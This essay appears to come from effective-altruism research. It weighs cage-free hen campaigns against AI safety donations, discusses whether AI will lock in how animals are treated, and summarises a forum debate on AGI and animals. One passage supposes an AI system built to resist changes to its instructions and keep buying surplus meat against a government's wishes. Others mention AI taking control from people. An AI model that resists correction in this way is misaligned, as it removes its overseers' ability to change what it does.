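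A hen in Poland also gains less from a pledge than a hen in a country that still allows bare battery cages. The European Union banned those cages in 2012, so Polish hens move out of "furnished" cages, which already give them somewhere to nest. Leaving a furnished cage relieves about a fifteenth as much suffering as leaving a battery cage under the pain weights Šimčikas took from a small survey, but more than half as much under the weights that the charity incubator Ambitious Impact uses.

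Campaigners can also try to change the law. Rethink Priorities studied three US ballot initiatives that improved housing for hens, and estimated that they helped about 44% as many hen-years per dollar as corporate campaigns, for each year of effect. But voters passed all three, so the estimate leaves out the money spent on initiatives that fail, which a fair average would include.

### Whether companies keep their pledges

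More than 2,700 companies have pledged to go cage-free, most of them by 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat*. *Tactics In Practice* (Polanco 2026) reports that by 2 February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of the cage-free pledges due before 2026. Seven months earlier, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas) reported a rate of 92% for pledges due by 2024. Unless the two counts used different methods, companies with a 2025 deadline did much worse than those with earlier ones.

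The 64% falls in the middle of the 48% to 84% that Šimčikas predicted in 2019. This is encouraging but doesn't quite confirm his forecast, because he predicted the share of hens, not of pledges, and assumed that campaigners would spend little on enforcement. Counting pledges gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, a major US grocery chain, missed its 2025 deadline.

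Other measures give quite different impressions:

- FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* covers an assessment of 149 large food companies. Of those that use eggs, 69% have promised to eliminate cages, but only 18% have completely done so.
- MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025* reports that the average company tracked by Compassion in World Farming is 85% of the way to cage-free, up from 75% in 2023.
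- Mercy For Animals' *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026) puts cage-free production at 82% in the UK, 47% in the US and 21% in Canada.

The US figure was just under 6% at the start of 2016. Šimčikas calculated that it would have to reach between 62% and 80% by 2026 for every company to keep its pledge, so many companies have not kept theirs. But 47% is slightly higher than the average of 43% that 31 egg producers predicted for 2025 in a survey he cites.

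Progress is slowest in Asia. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023, the latest year available. It says it will end its global commitment. Some American companies have also dropped theirs. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among those that removed their policies, while Hershey and Campbell's kept theirs.

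Pledges for chickens raised for meat have done far worse than cage-free pledges. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies for changes such as slower-growing breeds and more space, and companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due before 2026. Šimčikas had guessed 24%, with a range from 1% to 94%. A campaign for meat chickens may therefore not match the cage-free record.

It is harder to tell how much of the change campaigners caused, because researchers have to guess how many hens would have been cage-free anyway. Faunalytics, which published Polanco's analysis, points out that laws may explain some of the rise in pledges, since ten US states have restricted battery cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Šimčikas tried to allow for this by assuming that 18% to 26% of American eggs would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns.

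### What the next dollar does

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, judged that the next dollar spent on farm animals does about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in Šimčikas's analysis. That lowers the estimate from 54 hen-years per dollar to about 11.

This is a funder's judgement, not a measurement, but there are good reasons to expect a fall. By 2018, companies that used nearly 70% of America's hens had made pledges. The Humane League acknowledges that the companies still in breach are often the most stubborn. In Poland, Šimčikas expects future cage-free spending to help about a quarter as many hens per dollar as past spending did. But most of that drop seems to come from higher pay, because past campaigns were only about 34% more effective per full-time worker than future ones. The funder's figure of a fifth may therefore be too pessimistic for groups that always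 paid normal salaries.

### Why three comparisons with bed nets disagree

During a forum debate in 2024, people cited three estimates of how much more good cage-free campaigns do per dollar than the best global health charities. The estimates were 35 times, 60 times and 1,500 times. All three used Šimčikas's count of chickens, the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimate of hours in pain and Rethink Priorities' moral weight for a chicken.

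The forum replication of Rethink Priorities' calculation began with 42 hens per dollar, which is Šimčikas's 54 hen-years per dollar divided by the 1.3 years a hen spends laying. It then subtracted 40% because future campaigns will probably be less effective, leaving about 25 hens per dollar.

The next step was to value the pain each hen avoids. A caged hen spends 323 hours of her life in "disabling" distress because she has no nest, compared with 16 hours for a hen in a cage-free barn. Rethink Priorities assumes that a year of disabling pain is as bad as losing 2 to 10 years of healthy life, so 307 fewer hours are worth 0.07 to 0.35 DALYs. Adding the other kinds of pain gives about 0.24 DALYs per hen, before any discount for her being a chicken:

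*25.2 hens × 0.24 × 0.332 = 2 DALYs per dollar*

The Against Malaria Foundation averts about 20 DALYs per $1,000 on the figures used in the debate. The replication's estimate for cage-free campaigns is about 100 times that, though the other results differ.

The 60 came from a report by Laura Duffy at Rethink Priorities. She assumed that caged hens lay for 1.6 years and cage-free hens for 1.2, but kept pain figures that cover about one year for both. This spread a caged hen's pain over a longer life, which made cages look less harmful and lowered the result by around 40%. Derek Shiller, also of Rethink Priorities, replied that farmers do tend to keep caged hens laying for longer. He didn't know whether leaving the pain figures unchanged was an oversight or a deliberately cautious choice.

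The figure of 35 came from the default settings of Rethink Priorities' online comparison tool, which gave about 700 DALYs per $1,000. The replication could not explain that result and concluded that some of the default inputs were wrong.

Vasco Grilo's estimate of 1,500 times used values for pain that were roughly ten times Rethink Priorities' in general and a hundred times for the worst kind. He also made no deduction for future campaigns being less effective. He has since lowered his value for disabling pain tenfold and adopted Open Philanthropy's figure of one fifth for future campaigns. These and other changes reduce his estimate to 462 times for hens leaving battery cages.

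Replacing the replication's 40% deduction with the one fifth gives about 670 DALYs per $1,000, or 33 times as much as bed nets. Keeping the 40% deduction but weighting hens by neuron count gives 17 DALYs per $1,000, which is no better than bed nets. All three original estimates put campaigns ahead, but they share so many inputs that their agreement adds little evidence.

### What a dollar does for AI safety

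Any estimate of the risk removed by AI safety spending needs two numbers:

*risk removed = (chance of catastrophe without the spending) × (share of that chance the spending removes)*

The surveys of researchers described earlier provide only the chance of catastrophe. They don't ask what $1 billion would change.

Few people have published a figure for the share of AI risk that a given sum would remove. In a 2021 paper defending longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assumed what they regarded as a very cautious 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century. They estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. At 1%, the spending lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, the same rate per dollar as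 the hypothetical $1 million gift with a one in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The estimate that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk was meant as a lower bound, but it was a judgement, not the result of studying what past safety projects had achieved. Someone who accepts the 1% but puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% gets a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times the original 0.001. If $1 billion would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the reduction is a hundred times smaller than it would be with 1%, at the same chance of catastrophe.

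Rethink Priorities' comparison tool also includes projects to reduce existential risk, but users either enter their own judgements about the key inputs or accept its researchers' defaults. Duffy's figure of 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion, mentioned earlier, is a target, not an estimate of what any project achieves.

Nobody can check these numbers against outcomes. If the world reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, safety work may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. If a catastrophe does happen, nobody will be able to tell from it whether the spending had lowered the odds. Forecasters can improve at predicting elections because there are many elections, but they get no such practice with AI catastrophes. Researchers can observe whether companies adopt a safety technique or whether it stops a model from misbehaving in a test, but they can't convert those results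 into percentage points of extinction risk.

It is also uncertain what would have happened without cage-free campaigns, but this uncertainty is much smaller than for AI safety. Estimates of how much sooner farms go cage-free because of the campaigns range from a few years to a few decades. Reasonable guesses about the effect of AI safety spending can easily differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Where the two break even

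Instead of guessing what AI safety spending achieves, a donor can calculate how much it would have to achieve to match cage-free campaigns. Rethink Priorities estimates that these campaigns avert 70 to 1,000 DALYs per $1,000, depending mostly on how much moral weight a chicken is given. At those rates, $1 billion would avert between 70 million and 1 billion DALYs.

The 8.2 billion people alive today have about 328 billion years of life left between them, at 40 years each. The reduction in extinction risk that would do as much good is therefore

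*70 million ÷ 328 billion = 0.02 percentage points*

at the low end, and 1 billion ÷ 328 billion, or 0.3 percentage points, at the high end. The table also shows the break-even point if humanity would otherwise last another thousand or million years at today's population, and each of those years of human life counts equally.

| DALYs averted by $1,000 of cage-free campaigns | People alive today only | Another 1,000 years | Another million years |
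|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (neuron count) | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 |
| 70 (Rethink Priorities, low weight) | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| 670 (replication, using the one fifth) | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.000008 |
| 1,000 (Rethink Priorities' own weight) | 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.000012 |
| 4,590 (Grilo, revised) | 1.4 | 0.056 | 0.000056 |

*Percentage points by which $1 billion must cut extinction risk to match the campaigns.*

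If only people alive today count, Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.001 percentage points is too small for AI safety to match the campaigns in any row. It would avert the equivalent of about 3 DALYs per $1,000, fewer than bed nets avert. If the chance of extinction is 10% and $1 billion removes 1% of it, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, and AI safety does more good per dollar than the two lowest estimates for campaigns but less than the three highest. So even a donor who thinks extinction is fairly likely can reasonably choose hen campaigns, unless she also thinks the money would remove a larger share of the risk.

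Counting future people changes the result a great deal. With another thousand years, 0.001 percentage points is just enough to exceed Rethink Priorities' low figure. With another million years, it exceeds even Grilo's estimate by a factor of about 18, but the million-year column depends on the world becoming very safe after AI and leaves out future animals.

For the donor with $1 million, the break-even probability is a thousand times smaller. If she counts only people alive now and uses Rethink Priorities' range, her gift would need between a one in 4.7 million and a one in 330,000 chance of preventing extinction. She can ask a safety group why it thinks its project meets that threshold. A good answer would still be a guess, but it would describe the steps by which the project might matter and give a rough probability for each, so she could dispute them.

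### How much more money each field can use

The break-even calculations assume that each dollar does as much good as the last. That can't hold for $1 billion of cage-free campaigns, which is more than three times the farm animal movement's yearly budget. Rethink Priorities staff found that, for a budget of $100 million, how quickly returns fall may matter more than anything else. In one comparison between animals and global health, assuming that returns fall faster for animals moved nearly the whole budget to global health. With a budget of $1 million, the same assumption still left 77% for animals.

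Returns in AI safety will fall too, especially if the field receives much of the new money from AI companies. The donor therefore learns more by asking each group what it would do with her gift than by comparing totals for the two fields.

### Whether the money could do harm

None of the AI safety figures above include the possibility that some spending raises the risk. Research that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, which can bring in money for building more powerful systems. A safety team can also make a company look responsible enough to continue work it should have stopped.

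Estimates of how much AI safety spending reduces risk should subtract any risk it adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 billion of projects lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points through better safety methods but raises it by 0.09 points by speeding up AI. The net reduction is 0.01 points, below Rethink Priorities' lower break-even of 0.02 if only people alive today count. If the increase were 0.11 points, the donor would be paying to make extinction more likely, and the expected harm would be greater if future generations also count. She can reduce this danger by funding work that has little commercial use, such as independent testing for dangerous abilities, or policy work that gives regulators the power to halt a project.

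Cage-free campaigns can also do harm. Hens in barns break more keel bones and peck each other more than hens in cages, and more of them may die while farmers learn to run the new system. They also lay slightly fewer eggs, so farmers need about 6% more hens for the same output. Animal Charity Evaluators concludes that deaths fall as farmers gain experience, and that hens are still better off out of cages because they can walk, spread their wings and use a nest. Researchers can measure most of these harms on farms, and campaigners can change what they ask for if the harms are worse than expected.

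## Whether advanced AI will settle the long-run fate of animals

Anyone who funds work on AI for animals is betting that advanced AI will determine how animals live for a very long time. The bet assumes that AI will greatly change the lives of farmed and wild animals, as Harris argued in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, and that whatever people or AI systems decide during that change will last.

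AI could transform farming without settling the long-run fate of animals. Machines have changed farming enormously since 1850, but nobody in 1850 settled how people would treat chickens in 2026. If AI changes farming in the same way, later campaigners and governments will still be able to change how animals are treated, for better or worse.

If a decision has the same chance of being overturned every year, it lasts on average for 1 divided by that chance, which is 20 years at 5% and 10,000 years at 0.01%. The earlier example, in which AI improves farmed animals' lives for 25,000 years, requires a yearly chance of only 0.004%. Hardly any law or company policy has ever been that secure, so people who expect lock-in have to explain what AI would change.

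### How a decision could become permanent

One way animal farming could persist is through a law that outlives its purpose. Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, point out that the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy "surplus" farm products. Most meat now sells, so the department buys only what is left over. But if cheap substitutes replaced nearly all meat sales, nearly all meat would be surplus. If the government still had to buy it, farmers could go on raising animals that almost nobody wanted to eat. The bill would be huge, but a government that AI had made very rich could afford it, and the farm lobby would fight to keep the payments.

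AI could also make such a law harder to get rid of. Bad laws often weaken with age, because officials stop enforcing them and judges reinterpret them. An AI system that ran the purchases would keep making them indefinitely. If its makers had built it to resist changes to its instructions, even a government that wanted to end the purchases might struggle to do so.

Advanced AI could also settle the fate of animals by concentrating power. Today an animal welfare campaign that fails in Texas can still succeed in Germany. If one government or company controlled the most capable AI, its attitude to animals might apply everywhere, and no election or rival could remove it. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* describes a milder danger, in which the few people who control AGI use it for cancer research, national security and profit, and give little attention to meat substitutes.

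Values could become fixed too. Lewis Bollard has warned that an AI that learns from how people behave today may learn that mass cruelty is acceptable as long as it is hidden. Michael St Jules, who commented on Vaintrob and West's review, suspects that cultures change mainly because older people die and younger people grow up with different values. If AI greatly extended human lives, human values might change more slowly, and habits such as eating meat could last much longer.

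Even rules meant to protect nature could lock in suffering. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives all beings a right not to have their genetic structure modified in ways that threaten their integrity. If that right became permanent, it could stop people from genetically altering farmed animals so that they feel less pain.

People have reached all these possibilities by reasoning, and none of them has happened. Vaintrob and West didn't know of any concrete project that would prevent a lock-in, and they thought many misguided policies would not last very long. The example of government purchases is the most persuasive because the policy already exists and a lobby supports it.

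### Whether cheap substitutes would end farming

Vaintrob and West compare farmed animals to the oxen that tractors replaced. The comparison holds if people want only what the animal provides, as farmers wanted only a ploughed field from an ox. But some people who buy steak care whether it came from a cow.

The optimists Bollard describes expect AI to develop cheaper and tastier substitutes for animal products. The main candidate is cultivated or "clean" meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. Bella, a forum contributor, considers how transformative AI might help in *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* (2026), a post written with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The main technical obstacles are the liquid that feeds the cells, the design of the bioreactors and the scaffolds that give the meat its structure. Automated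 laboratories could work on several of these problems at once, and could run many experiments quickly because the cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours. Bella judges that there is more than a 20% chance that AI will deliver a "technological roadmap" to competitive cultivated meat within about 15 years. One of Bella's main reasons for doubt is that AI will also make ordinary farming cheaper.

The cost of cultivated meat is still disputed. In *Room for optimism on cultured meat?*, david_reinstein (2025) shared a report claiming that the simplest products are already more or less cost-effective, contrary to earlier analyses. But the report comes from a venture capital firm that has invested in cultivated meat. In 2026, The Unjournal was still inviting people to a workshop on the question and looking for experts to evaluate the main cost studies (*Cost of Cultured Meat*).

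Production would also have to grow enormously. One analysis cited in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* estimates that making 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. At that rate, replacing all meat would take roughly 3,700 to 15,000 times the industry's capacity. Better cell growth would reduce the capacity needed, and AI might speed up construction, so Clatterbuck no longer treats capacity as a significant bottleneck.

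A roadmap and factories would still leave regulators, politicians and shoppers to persuade. The same post illustrates the problem by giving each step a chance of success:

*0.95 (science) × 0.85 (manufacturing) × 0.5 (regulators) × 0.4 (politics) × 0.7 (shoppers) = 0.11*

These numbers are illustrative, and the steps aren't really independent, but they show where people disagree. The science and manufacturing steps together have an 81% chance of succeeding, so most of the doubt comes from the last three steps. One reader objected that superintelligent AI would make regulators and political opposition irrelevant. If that is right and shoppers remain just as hard to persuade, the overall probability rises from 11% to 57%.

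### Bans, taste and cheaper animal meat

Politicians have started banning cultivated meat before most people could buy it. By late March 2026, five US states (Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska) had banned it, and Indiana, Texas and South Dakota had temporary bans. Italy and Hungary have also banned or restricted it. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* attributes these measures largely to farm lobbies, which would have more to fear from cultivated meat if it became cheap.

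A ban would also become more costly to keep, because states that allowed the product could attract investment and jobs. One forum commenter expects that governments will eventually find it easier to subsidise animal farming than to ban cultivated meat. The commenter also thinks that once the EU approves one cultivated product, a single court case could overturn national bans. Subsidising farms instead of banning cultivated meat would let shoppers choose it, but could also keep farms open with few customers, as in Vaintrob and West's example.

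Religious approval is another obstacle. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved cultivated meat under certain conditions. Bella says that current production methods don't meet them, and that without halal certification the product may be no use to 2 billion people.

Cultivated meat might not outcompete animal meat even where it is legal. As *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* explains, the robots and biological knowledge that would make cultivated meat cheap would make animal meat cheaper too. Feed would become the main cost of both. Cultivated meat could save some of that feed, because a cow uses energy to move and grow bones. A shrimp wastes much less, needing under 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it grows. Cultivated beef might therefore become cheaper than farmed beef long before cultivated shrimp could compete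 with farmed shrimp, in which case the animals farmed in the largest numbers would be among the last to benefit.

If animal meat and cultivated meat both become very cheap, price will hardly affect which one people buy. A millionaire who could buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 would choose whichever she liked better. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that only 13% of consumers would prefer cultivated meat today. Hardly anyone has tasted it, so this figure is weak evidence of what people will want once every shop sells it, but it gives no reason to assume they will switch.

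Estimates of whether AI will end factory farming differ mostly on whether cultivated meat would replace animal meat once it works. The estimates assume human survival and multiply the chance that cultivated meat works by the chance that it then replaces animal meat. Bentham's Bulldog gives 80% and 70%, or 56% overall. The post on factory farms accepts the 80% but lowers the second figure to 40%, or 32% overall. Matt Reardon, whom the post criticises, is reportedly about 99% sure that farming will end. He thinks only a pathological attachment to tradition would keep people raising animals when there are far more efficient ways to use matter and energy. The post replies that eating soybeans is already more efficient than eating animals, yet most people still eat animals.

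Great wealth could also lead farms to treat animals better, because the cost of doing so would become trivial. But farms already forgo many improvements that would cost very little, so they may not make others just because those become affordable.

Even if meat production ended, people would still use animals for research, fur and medical materials, and might find new uses for them. One forum contributor worries that if cheap substitutes replace almost all factory farming, society will lose its one chance to end the practice for moral reasons. People who had never decided that farming chickens was wrong might not object to using animals in some new way.

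### Dickens's two futures

Michael Dickens thinks animal advocates who discuss bans and consumer choices are imagining a future too much like the present. He considers only two futures plausible. In one, AI progress slows, either because it hits a limit or because people deliberately stop until they know how to make AI safe. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. He finds it implausible that transformative AI will arrive and factory farming will continue.

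His argument starts from the definition of AGI as a system that can do any cognitive job, which includes running campaigns, drafting laws and governing as well as doing research. He expects superintelligent AI to follow soon after. If it worked 100 times as fast as people, five years might bring 500 years of progress, including machines that build copies of themselves. Anyone who could build such machines could easily grow meat for less than it costs to raise an animal. He therefore thinks it is inconsistent to predict that AI will perfect cultivated meat but leave today's food regulators in place.

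That is a good objection to forecasts in which only the laboratories change. But it doesn't show that farming would end, because people might still want farms after AI made them unnecessary. If people were still in control and still wanted meat from real animals, superintelligence could supply it on any scale. Whether an aligned AI would try to change their minds depends on its values.

Dickens's claim also depends on a strong meaning of "transformative". AI that changed the world only as much as the industrial revolution did would still count as transformative, and industrialisation left people eating more meat. Dickens could answer that AI would not stay at that level for long, but even ten years of farming at today's scale amounts to a combined 400 billion years of life for farmed land animals.

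He may also have left out a middle future. In the comments on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, some readers who follow AI safety expected biological humans to survive only as a small minority, like the Amish today. An animal advocate replied that digital minds might leave the Earth to these people, who could keep farming animals for perhaps a thousand years.

### Bollard's six scenarios

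Bollard had described a wider range of futures in a July 2025 comment on Vaintrob and West's review. He questioned their advice to disregard most effects an action might have after the transformation. He asked whether McDonald's cage-free egg policy would still matter in 2050 and gave six possibilities. Dickens later added his own probabilities.

| The world in 2050 | Does the egg policy still matter? | Dickens's probability |
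|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| People remain but eat completely different food, such as cultivated meat | No | 15% |
| Radical change: people eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| Radical change: McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AGI turns out to be more like the internet | Yes | Almost zero |
| No AGI | Yes | 15% |

Bollard accepted that the first three were possible but didn't find them obviously more likely than the last three. He thought people might still want cheap, convenient food from a familiar brand however strange the world became, and he saw no clear reason why McDonald's would drop the policy even if it replaced all its staff with machines.

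West replied that a McDonald's without human workers already implies a very strange world. Companies have felt justified in abandoning cage-free pledges after egg prices rose by about 40%, so an economic upheaval would give them a much better excuse. Farmers might also replace cages with something more profitable and possibly crueller, which the pledge wouldn't cover. West has good reasons to doubt that pledges would last, but these are weaker reasons to think that animal farming would end, since it could easily continue after companies broke all their promises about it.

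Dickens's probabilities make ordinary farming more likely to continue than his two futures suggest. His 65% includes a 50% chance that everyone dies. If people survive, his figures imply a 30% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by 2050 and another 10% for the third, fourth and fifth scenarios together. Another commenter, zdgroff, thought it more likely than not that AGI's effects would either take more than ten years to arrive or not be radical. Dickens says he isn't arguing against traditional advocacy, which he thinks makes sense for people planning for slower progress.

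### What AI is doing on farms now

Farmers already use much simpler AI for single tasks, such as estimating the weight of fish from video. Williamson, McAuliffe and McKay (2025), in *How AI is affecting farmed aquatic animals*, found 91 companies selling AI tools to fish and shrimp farms. More than half sold tools for managing stock and growth. Feed tools were the least common, although feed makes up 50% to 70% of operating costs.

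Rethink Priorities published the second part of this work, *How AI is Affecting Farmed Aquatic Animals*, in June 2026. It covers 66 specialist companies and finds their tools in use in 71 countries. Experts estimated that AI is used by about 15% of salmon producers overall and about 75% of the top producers. For shrimp, the figures were under 10% and about 25%. These estimates are rough because they come from only three experts, just one of whom specialises in shrimp.

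On salmon farms, the most widely used tools estimate the total weight of the fish, which helps farmers decide how much to feed them and when to slaughter them. On shrimp farms, underwater sound sensors detect whether the shrimp are eating, and the system adjusts their feed to match. The technology isn't always reliable. One automatic feeder turned on by itself in the early hours and dropped 11 tons of feed into a single cage. Farmers hold back mainly because they can't tell whether the tools will pay for themselves. But the shrimp expert said producers were finding it increasingly hard to compete without AI feeding, and predicted that AI could cover more than 70% of Ecuador's shrimp farming area within five years.

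Rethink Priorities left the effects on animal welfare for a third report, though some benefits seem likely. Norway requires farms to count lice by hand on at least 20 fish per site every week, and cameras would spare the fish that handling. Earlier disease detection could also save many animals, since 15.4% of Norway's farmed salmon died in 2024.

However, better health may let farmers treat animals worse. Disease and death currently limit how closely farmers can crowd animals and how hard they can push them. Bollard worries that AI could find ways to push animals further while keeping them alive. On land, according to Plant Based News, companies are already marketing "high-tech" cages that use AI, and the equipment maker Meyn uses AI to automate chicken slaughter. Lower costs could also lead farmers to raise more animals.

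Advocates can use AI too. Xia and Taylor suggest it could check footage from farms, supply chain records and satellite images to see whether companies keep their welfare promises. But advocates would need access to the footage, and farmers may avoid systems that could expose them. Rethink Priorities suggests that some farmers might stop using accurate lice counters if the counts led to penalties, though it gives no documented case.

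Xia and Taylor think animal advocates and the animal industry will mostly have access to the same AI tools, but that the industry often has much more money and staff to use them. Small advocacy groups may adapt faster than companies with expensive buildings and complicated supply chains. Companies could argue that AI monitoring makes cage-free housing unnecessary. Even a real improvement in welfare could make animal farming more profitable and therefore harder to end.

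For now, AI probably helps producers more than advocates. Producers buy most of the AI tools used on farms, and they choose them to increase profits. Advocates' best uses of AI depend on information that producers control. A law requiring farms to share their monitoring data would do more to change this than giving advocates better software.

### Where AI decides and where campaigns do

AI would settle the fate of farmed animals if it took control from people, in which case animal farming would probably end. It would also do so if superintelligence remade society while people stayed in charge. The outcome would then depend on those people's values and their AI systems' goals, and today's cage-free pledges would have almost no influence. Advocacy before then could still matter if it had shaped those values or goals.

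Ordinary advocacy would be decisive if AI stalled or turned out to be about as important as the internet. Campaigners and their opponents would both have better tools, but companies, voters and courts would still decide how hens live. The donor's cage-free campaign would keep most of its value in either case, and it would also help hens in the years before any transformation.

Both would matter if AI made good substitutes cheap but governments and shoppers kept their power. AI would make it possible to end factory farming, and advocates might determine whether that happened, by getting bans on substitutes repealed or stopping governments from buying unwanted meat. This is also the scenario in which farm law could most plausibly lock in factory farming, because a law can keep farms open only if some institution survives to enforce it. Someone who shares Dickens's view that current politics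 will lose all force should therefore worry less about farm subsidies and more about who controls AI and what it values.

AI is more likely to be decisive for wild animals than for farmed ones. Without advanced AI, wild animals' lives will probably continue much as they are, because there are so few tested ways of helping them. Vaintrob and West also think wild animals are the most likely to remain in a transformed world. A donor who cares mainly about wild animals therefore has more reason to focus on AI than one who cares mainly about hens.

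## Whether an AI aligned with human values would value animals

If advanced AI ends up deciding how animals live, their welfare will depend a lot on whether an AI that is good for people would also be good for animals. In the last week of March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum asked its members to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals".

### The vote

Logged-in users could place their icon on a slider on the forum's front page, anywhere from full disagreement to full agreement, and add a comment. In *Announcing*, the organisers had proposed the wording "it'll probably go well" and defined "probably" as 70%. A reader objected that a sliding scale doesn't suit a threshold, because someone who puts the chance at 60% should simply disagree and someone at 80% should agree. The organisers dropped "probably", but some people kept using the 70% definition.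 Michael Dickens, whose estimate was about 70%, wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle.

Steven Rouk, commenting on the final vote in Tremlett's discussion thread, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree". Only forum users who cared enough about the question voted, so the result can't show what effective altruists in general think, let alone AI researchers.

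People also used the same end of the slider to mean different things, so an average of their votes would mean very little. Jim Buhler voted 0% because he thought nobody should assume a good outcome or a bad one. Another voter, who put his disagreement at 90% to 95%, expected an AI aligned with human values to optimise the systems that now exploit animals. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, said he would vote 0% if AGI meant a machine nobody could control, because his expectations would then not matter.

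Peter Wildeford, who voted near the middle, pointed out that the statement has two readings. On the causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. On the evidential reading, if AGI goes well for humans for whatever reason, it has probably gone well for animals too. For example, economic growth might make meat substitutes so cheap that factory farms close. Animals would then do well in the same future as people, but not because anyone had aligned the AI.

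Wildeford is more worried on the causal reading. He fears that AI, by imitating people, will learn the values they held around 2025, and that the fate of animals will then depend on how human morality develops. On the evidential reading, he thinks rapid growth will probably move society away from factory farming, though he says this is far from guaranteed. A donor needs the causal reading to judge whether AI safety work helps animals, and the evidential reading to judge whether animals will need separate help once people are safe.

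### The case for pessimism

Eckerström Liedholm estimates about a 30% chance that AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans. He starts from 50%, which he reasons is what someone who knew nothing would say, and lowers it because most of the considerations he found point towards a bad outcome. He spent only a few days on the question and says he is very uncertain.

His main reason is that if AGI goes well for humans, it will most likely be because it adopted something close to the values of an average person today. Those values permit factory farming. People express some concern for animals in surveys, but many buy food as if the suffering of farmed animals hardly mattered, and they care even less about rats and flies. An AI successfully aligned with such values would be indifferent to animals. He also expects animals to do worse the sooner AGI arrives, because people would have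 less time to improve their values before an AI locked those values in.

He does think AGI may well make animal farming obsolete. But cheap meat substitutes would do nothing for wild animals, and he sees much less reason to expect an AI to help them.

In the discussion thread, the most common argument for pessimism was technology's record. Over the past two centuries people have become richer, healthier and better fed, while farms have confined far more animals in worse conditions. The commenter alene argued that this happens because people put their own goals first and accept harm to animals as a side effect. She imagined an AI that develops a way to keep pets alive as software after they die. It might run tests on 100,000 copies of a dog's brain, many of which would suffer, and most owners would prefer not to know.

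Erich Grunewald accepts the record but thinks people's values towards animals have improved. He thinks pets and working animals are probably treated better than they once were, but that technology outweighed this progress by making meat so cheap. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which may have left many people worse off before it made them better off. The record is good evidence that wealth alone doesn't help farmed animals, but weaker evidence about the effects of a technology that might remove the reason for farming them.

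### The case for optimism

OscarD, a forum member, expects very cheap intelligence to remove today's trade-offs, so that the future depends mostly on what people ultimately value. Far more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. In a very rich society, even a small share of the wealth could pay for large improvements for animals.

This argument assumes that cost is what stops people from acting on their concern. In a discussion hosted by Tremlett (2026) in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities pointed out that wealthy societies have industrialised animal farming while reporting more concern for animals. She also questioned whether new wealth would reach people who wanted to spend it on animals.

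Other optimists expect AI to help people think more carefully about ethics, or to do that thinking for them. Some evidence suggests that reflection favours animals. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2016) found that 60% of ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of people outside philosophy. However, the ethicists ate meat at about the same rate as the others. People who choose to study ethics may also have differed from everyone else before they began.

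Dickens reached his 70% by dividing the futures in which people align a superintelligent AI into two groups. He gives a 30% chance that people have time to find what he calls a deep solution, either because AI progress turns out to be slow or because humanity deliberately holds off. Such a solution would have an 80% chance of being good for animals. He gives another 15% chance that today's techniques, or extensions of them, turn out to work, in which case the chance for animals is only 50%. The overall figure is therefore

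*(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70*

The calculation assumes that people who get more time always find a deep solution. If they found one only half the time, the result would still be 65%. The 80% and the 50% are both guesses, and the result has to lie between them. Dickens chose 50% because he had no idea which way today's techniques would turn out.

### What "goes well" means

Lee Wall, who also took part in the symposium, predicted that the question would produce a lot of false disagreement, because people meant different things by AGI going well for humans. The answers below support this prediction.

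| Who | "Well" for humans | "Well" for animals | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckerström Liedholm | At least as well off as today | A clearly better balance of experiences than today, with more good than bad | About 30% |
| Alistair Stewart | Many people want to help animals and have the means to do it | An end to animal exploitation and wild animal suffering | Yes, but such a future is unlikely |
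| VRehnberg | People survive | Better off than if they were extinct | Probably yes |

Eckerström Liedholm requires little for a future to count as good for humans, but much more for it to count as good for animals. He counts even mediocre futures, in which people live much as they do now, as good for humans, and animals are least likely to benefit in those futures. Wall would not count a future as good for humans if AI had locked in today's values or left a few people with all the power. This excludes many of the ways animals could lose out in a future that is good for humans.

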